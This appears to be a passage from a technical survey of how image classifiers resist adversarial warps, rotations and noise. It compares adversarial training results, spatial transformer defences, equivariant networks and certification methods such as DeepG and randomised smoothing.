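| Training | Unaltered | FGSM | PGD noise | Displacement | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.6% | 36.9% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Noise, several steps | 85.7% | 54.9% | 44.9% | 45.6% | 11.6% |
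| Displacement, several steps | 91.0% | 57.0% | 18.7% | 70.8% | 13.4% |
| Joint, several steps | 76.4% | 55.8% | 50.4% | 60.2% | 29.6% |
| Noise, one step | 91.1% | 90.5% | 58.4% | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| Displacement, one step | 94.1% | 73.2% | 35.8% | 65.7% | 30.5% |
| Joint, one step | 92.1% | 88.7% | 64.0% | 68.0% | 53.1% |

There are good reasons to doubt the figures that make the one-step joint network look much the best, though Zhang and Wang use the one-step version for the rest of their experiments. With 100 PGD steps instead of 20, its accuracy under noise fell from 64.0% to 52.7%, so 20 steps had not come close to the worst case. FGSM barely affects it, but this is weak evidence of robustness because training on one-step attacks can leave a network vulnerable to PGD. The single-pass network scored higher under FGSM (95.5%) than on unaltered pictures (91.8%).

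Another check is to compare the two orders of perturbation. As shown earlier, warping first and then adding noise can produce every picture that adding noise first can produce, so an ideal warp-first attack should lower accuracy at least as much. But the one-step joint network scored 53.1% under the warp-first attack and 48.5% under the noise-first attack, so the warp-first search missed some changes that would have fooled the network. The network's true accuracy under both perturbations is at most 48.5%.

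Zhang and Wang tested for a common problem in which training makes a network look robust only by spoiling the gradients that an attacker needs. The joint network kept 79.8% accuracy on examples made on a second network trained in the same way, far more than under direct attacks. If the transferred examples had worked better than the direct attack, the gradients would have been misleading, so this result makes that problem less likely. However, accuracy fell by 11 points when the direct attack was given extra steps, which shows that it had used too few. The networks trained with several steps are more reliable evidence, and the joint one kept 29.6% accuracy under both perturbations.

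### Whether the two kinds of robustness conflict

In the several-step rows, joint training on displacement and noise lowers accuracy under displacement from 70.8% to 60.2%, and accuracy on unaltered pictures by 15 points, compared with training on displacement alone. Accuracy under noise rises from 44.9% with noise training to 50.4% with joint training. That gain may not come from the warps, because the joint network trained for 300 passes through the data and the noise network for 100.

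Zhang and Wang conclude that robustness to noise and robustness to displacement partly overlap. Training on noise alone raised accuracy under displacement from 0.1% to 45.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 7.3% to 76.7% on photographs of house numbers (SVHN). Training on displacement alone had a smaller benefit, raising accuracy under PGD noise from zero to 18.7%.

Engstrom and colleagues concluded that robustness to noise is largely independent of robustness to rotations and shifts. On CIFAR-10, a noise-trained network kept 6.02% accuracy under their grid search, compared with 2.80% for a standard one. On MNIST, noise training cut accuracy under the worst shift from 89.80% to 34.13%.

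The size of the warps can explain most of this disagreement. Moving a pixel by 0.3 pixels changes its value by less than 8 grey levels wherever neighbouring pixels differ by less than about 27 levels, as they do in the smoother parts of a photograph. Zhang and Wang's attack also moves neighbouring pixels independently, which makes it much like noise, so training on noise should help against it. A 30-degree rotation moves content at the edge of a 32-pixel picture by about 8 pixels, and training on small noise does little to prepare a network for that.

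Training on several perturbations doesn't guarantee protection against one that was left out. Laidlaw and Feizi's network trained on colour changes and noise kept 2.7% accuracy under a stAdv warp, while their network trained on noise alone kept 16.0%. Zhang and Wang's results don't cover rotations, since all their warps stay within 0.3 pixels. In the several-step tests, joint training lowered accuracy somewhat on unaltered pictures and under displacement, but not under noise. The one-step joint network resisted each attack better than the network trained only on that attack, though its figures are doubtful. These results don't show that resistance to warps and resistance to noise generally exclude each other.

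### A spatial transformer inside the victim

A defender could also use the spatial transformer for its original purpose. If it turned every picture upright before classification, an attacker would gain nothing by rotating the picture. But Jaderberg and colleagues also suggested placing the module deeper in the network, where it warps feature maps instead of the picture. Finnveden, Jansson and Lindeberg (*Understanding when spatial transformer networks do not support invariance*, 2020) proved that warping feature maps cannot, in general, undo rotations and changes of scale in the picture.

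Write $\Gamma$ for the layers before the module, $R$ for a rotation of the picture and $R^{-1}$ for the opposite rotation of the feature maps. For the module to cancel the attack, we would need

$$R^{-1}\,\Gamma(R\,x) = \Gamma(x).$$

Suppose one channel of a feature map responds to the letter W and another to the letter M. If a picture of a W is turned upside down, the M channel responds instead. A spatial transformer can rotate both channels back, but the response stays in the M channel because a spatial warp moves values only within each channel. Features that ignore orientation would avoid this problem, but a network needs features that distinguish edge orientations.

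Scaling causes a different failure. A filter has a fixed size, so if an object grows, the filter covers only part of it and computes values that never occurred in the original feature map. Shrinking the map afterwards can't recover the original values. Shifts are the exception, because a convolution gives the same responses at shifted positions. *Inability of spatial transformations of CNN feature maps to support invariant recognition* (2020) gives a fuller proof that covers several layers without assuming that each one behaves this way.

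Finnveden and colleagues tested the practical effect on MNIST digits rotated by up to 90 degrees either way. Random angles in that range have a standard deviation of about 52 degrees. A spatial transformer module at the input reduced this to 23.2 degrees, while one after the first convolutional layer reduced it only to 47.2. The error rate was 1.71% without a module, 1.08% with one at the input and 1.32% with one after the first convolutional layer. The best version had an error rate of 0.98%. It warped the input image, and its localisation network shared its first layer with the classifier.

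Sharing layers but warping the input also did best on house numbers, with an error rate of 3.26% when eight layers were shared. Warping the feature maps after those eight layers gave 4.00%, which was worse than the 3.88% with no spatial transformer. On photographs of plankton, one network learned to rotate its feature maps to a consistent angle but still did worse than networks that rotated the input image, as expected from the proof.

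These tests used random distortions rather than ones chosen by an attacker. Even when placed at the input, the module offers no guarantee, because the localisation network is an ordinary trained network that may predict the wrong angle. An attacker with full access can look for a warp or noise pattern that causes this error.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2021), a different group from those behind *Dense Transformer Networks* and Geo-TRAP, tested a module of this kind on adversarial examples in *Learning Defense Transformers for Counterattacking Adversarial Examples*. They froze a CIFAR-10 classifier and placed two trainable parts in front of it: a network that adjusts the image and a spatial transformer that applies an affine warp. They trained both parts on five noise attacks, without any warped examples.

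| Defence | Unaltered | PGD, 100 steps | stAdv | ADef |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.51% | 0.00% | 0.39% | 4.25% |
| One random transformation | 36.98% | 22.11% | 32.88% | 33.73% |
| Denoising network (HGD) | 93.23% | 90.51% | 44.71% | 82.57% |
| Many random transformations (BaRT) | 81.48% | 82.91% | 81.34% | 81.21% |
| Trained spatial transformer | 90.41% | 90.59% | 85.59% | 86.94% |

The recovery from 0.39% to 85.59% on an unseen type of attack is striking, but it resembles the result for blur when the attacker did not yet know about the blur. The examples appear to have been generated against the classifier alone, since they reduce its accuracy almost to zero. The new parts are differentiable, so an attacker can include them when computing a warp and find one that still fools the classifier after the correction.

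Their argument that a correcting warp exists is also weaker than it looks. They applied up to 1,000 random warps to each adversarial example and found that at least one usually restored the correct label. They stopped at the first warp that worked, but recognising it requires the correct label, which a defender doesn't have. Their theorem gives an upper bound on the distance between the network's features and those of the original. This bound grows with the size of the image, so it doesn't by itself show that the distance is small.

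The more recent *Geometrically Constrained and Token-Based Probabilistic Spatial Transformers* tests its constrained module on photographs of moths and on medical images. It reports better robustness than a plain classifier to rotated and rescaled test images. This robustness is useful when nobody controls the camera, but it means much less against an attacker, because average accuracy can be high even when worst-case accuracy is very low.

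### Building the symmetry into the layers

A network can also handle rotation by design, without estimating an angle. In a rotation-equivariant network, rotating the input predictably rotates the feature maps and, where needed, moves responses between channels. A spatial transformer can't move responses between channels, such as from the W channel to the M channel.

In *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations*, Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo (2018) attacked three such designs with rotations of up to 10 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels. Their success rate is the average share of attacks that work, not the share of images with at least one harmful warp. On CIFAR-10, the success rate of these rotations and shifts fell from 88.4% for an ordinary ResNet to 70.1% for a version whose layers are equivariant to 90-degree rotations and reflections. The success rate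 of stAdv fell only from 83.4% to 83.1%.

The average failure rate of 88% on CIFAR-10 at 10 degrees is surprisingly high, given that Engstrom's standard network failed on 39% of pictures under random warps of up to 30 degrees. Dumont and colleagues also noticed that the ordinary ResNet was fooled on fewer than 20% of the attempts for every picture of a bird, and concluded that it had learned unusually stable features for birds. But a network that answered "bird" for nearly every altered picture would produce the same pattern, and would fail on about nine pictures in ten. The way the experiment processed warped pictures may have caused this, which would make the 18-point improvement hard to interpret.

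On ImageNet, where the attacks succeeded much less often, a different equivariant design lowered the rate from 6.8% to 5.7% for combined rotations and shifts but raised it from 3.4% to 4.3% for shifts alone. A third design did worse than an ordinary network on rotated and shifted MNIST digits (20.5% against 6.2%), although it resisted stAdv better. None of the designs protected much against noise.

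*Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (2025) continues this line with layers for both rotation and scale, arranged in parallel or in sequence. Its rotation layers cover turns of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, so the exact guarantee does not cover an attacker who turns the picture by 10 degrees. For small shifts, Michaeli and Soudry's alias-free vision transformers, which lost less than one point of accuracy, are stronger evidence that a change of architecture can help.

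### Proving that no rotation works

Every test so far has relied on particular attacks, which may have missed warps that change the label. Certification is meant to prove that no warp in a given range can change the label. Testing rotation angles one by one can't prove this, because the network may fail at an angle between those tested.

DeepG, a certification method, treats each pixel's value as a function of the rotation angle $\varphi$ and encloses it between two straight lines:

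$$\underline{a}\,\varphi + \underline{b} \;\le\; x'(\varphi) \;\le\; \overline{a}\,\varphi + \overline{b}.$$

A verifier then carries the lines for all pixels through the network, layer by layer, to get a lower bound on the correct label's score and an upper bound on every other label's score. If the lower bound is higher than all the upper bounds, no angle in the range can fool the network. Otherwise, the network may have a real weakness, or the bounds may be too loose to tell.

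Interpolation makes the lines difficult to find. As the angle changes, the reading position moves across the picture, and the slope of the pixel's value jumps whenever the position crosses into a new square of four pixels. Older methods bounded every cosine, absolute value and maximum in the formula separately, and the slack from each step accumulated. DeepG bounds the whole function at once, as Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, explain:

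1. Sample some angles and fit the tightest line above (or below) the sampled values.
2. Compute a limit on how fast the gap between the line and the true value can change.
3. Divide the range into small pieces, measure the gap in the middle of each and use the limit from step 2 to move the line far enough to cover everything in between.

As a simpler example, suppose the reading position $t$ moves from 0 to 2 along a row of three pixels with values 20, 60 and 50. Sampling at 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 2 gives 20, 40, 55 and 50. The tightest line above these samples is $32.5 + 15t$. It gives 47.5 at the middle pixel, where the true value is 60, so it isn't yet a valid upper bound.

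The value rises by 40 per pixel and then falls by 10, while the line rises by 15 throughout, so the gap between them changes by at most 25 per pixel. We divide the range into four pieces of width 0.5. At the midpoint of each of the two central pieces, the value exceeds the line by 6.25. The gap could grow by another 25 × 0.25 = 6.25 before the piece's edge, so we raise the line by 12.5. The new line, $45 + 15t$, touches the peak exactly. In a real rotation the path is curved and the correction usually overshoots, but smaller pieces reduce the excess.

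Sloping lines also keep information that a fixed range of values would lose, because they bound every pixel in terms of the same rotation angle. If we know only that one pixel lies between 20 and 60 and another between 50 and 90, the verifier has to allow every combination of those values, including pictures that no rotation can produce.

DeepG was too slow for large tests. Cohen and colleagues built a faster version, Super-DeepG, by replacing the step-by-step searches with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate for all pixels at once. For CIFAR-10 rotations, the time per picture fell from 2,390 seconds to 7.6 with matching settings and to 1.9 with fewer samples. Part of the speedup comes from the hardware, because DeepG ran on an ordinary processor. Super-DeepG certified the same share of pictures as DeepG.

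| Data and network | Rotation, either way | Correct when unaltered | Certified | Pictures tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, from the DeepG study | 30° | 98% | 98% | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, from the DeepG study | 10° | 74% | 65% | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, trained for certification | 10° | 80.5% | 63.1% | 10,000 |
| TinyImageNet, trained for certification | 5° | 26.0% | 13.0% | 10,000 |

The CIFAR-10 guarantee in the second row means that the network labels 65 of the first 100 test pictures correctly at every angle from −10 to 10 degrees. With so few pictures, the share for the whole test set could easily differ by nine percentage points. The network in the third row was trained specifically for a faster, cruder method. Its figure is more precise because it covers 10,000 pictures.

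Splitting the range into smaller intervals and proving each one separately tightens the bounds a lot. On MNIST, 6-degree intervals certified 86% of pictures and 1-degree intervals certified 98%, which was every picture the network classified correctly. This takes much more computation when the attacker controls several parameters, because every combination of intervals needs its own proof. With an angle and two shifts, a hundred intervals for each would make a million combinations. The published results cover rotation, scaling, shearing and shifts separately, with shifts of up to one pixel on MNIST. They don't cover the 30-degree rotations combined with 3-pixel shifts that Engstrom and colleagues used on CIFAR-10.

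### Guarantees from random warps, and for displacement fields

Voting can also come with a guarantee, in a method called randomised smoothing. Suppose a classifier turns each picture by a random angle drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$ and returns the most likely label. If the attacker has already turned the picture by $\varphi$, the bell curve merely moves by $\varphi$. When the leading label has probability $p > 0.5$, it must keep its majority as long as

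$$|\varphi| < \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With $\sigma = 10$ degrees and $p = 0.9$, the guarantee reaches 12.8 degrees. The classifier can be any network, because the proof uses only its answers.

The argument assumes that turning a picture twice is the same as turning it once by the total angle. Interpolation breaks this assumption, since each turn blurs the picture and may cut off corners. Transformation-specific smoothing (TSS) therefore has to bound the interpolation error over the whole range of angles and subtract it from the guarantee. The probability $p$ also comes from a finite sample, so the result holds only with a stated confidence. Cohen and colleagues want deterministic proofs for a system that detects runways during aircraft landing, so they rule out smoothing.

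A displacement field has too many parameters for a proof to divide the parameter space into small boxes. A proof can instead bound each pixel separately by finding the lowest and highest values it can take. At the earlier edge between brightness 10 and 200, the last dark pixel can take any value from 10 to 67 if it may move by 0.3 pixels. These ranges are easy to compute, but together they allow neighbouring pixels along the edge to alternate between 10 and 67, which a smooth warp could not produce.

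Limiting how much neighbouring displacements can differ rules out such pictures. With a limit of 0.05 pixels, adjacent pixels along this edge can differ by at most 9.5 grey levels. The proof then covers a smaller and more realistic set of pictures, but verification takes much more computation because the verifier has to process neighbouring pixels together.

Any such guarantee also depends on the formula for the warp. Cohen and colleagues assume bilinear sampling of a stored picture. A tilted camera records a new image, including scenery outside the original frame, so a certificate for digital rotations of up to 10 degrees doesn't cover a camera tilted by 10 degrees.
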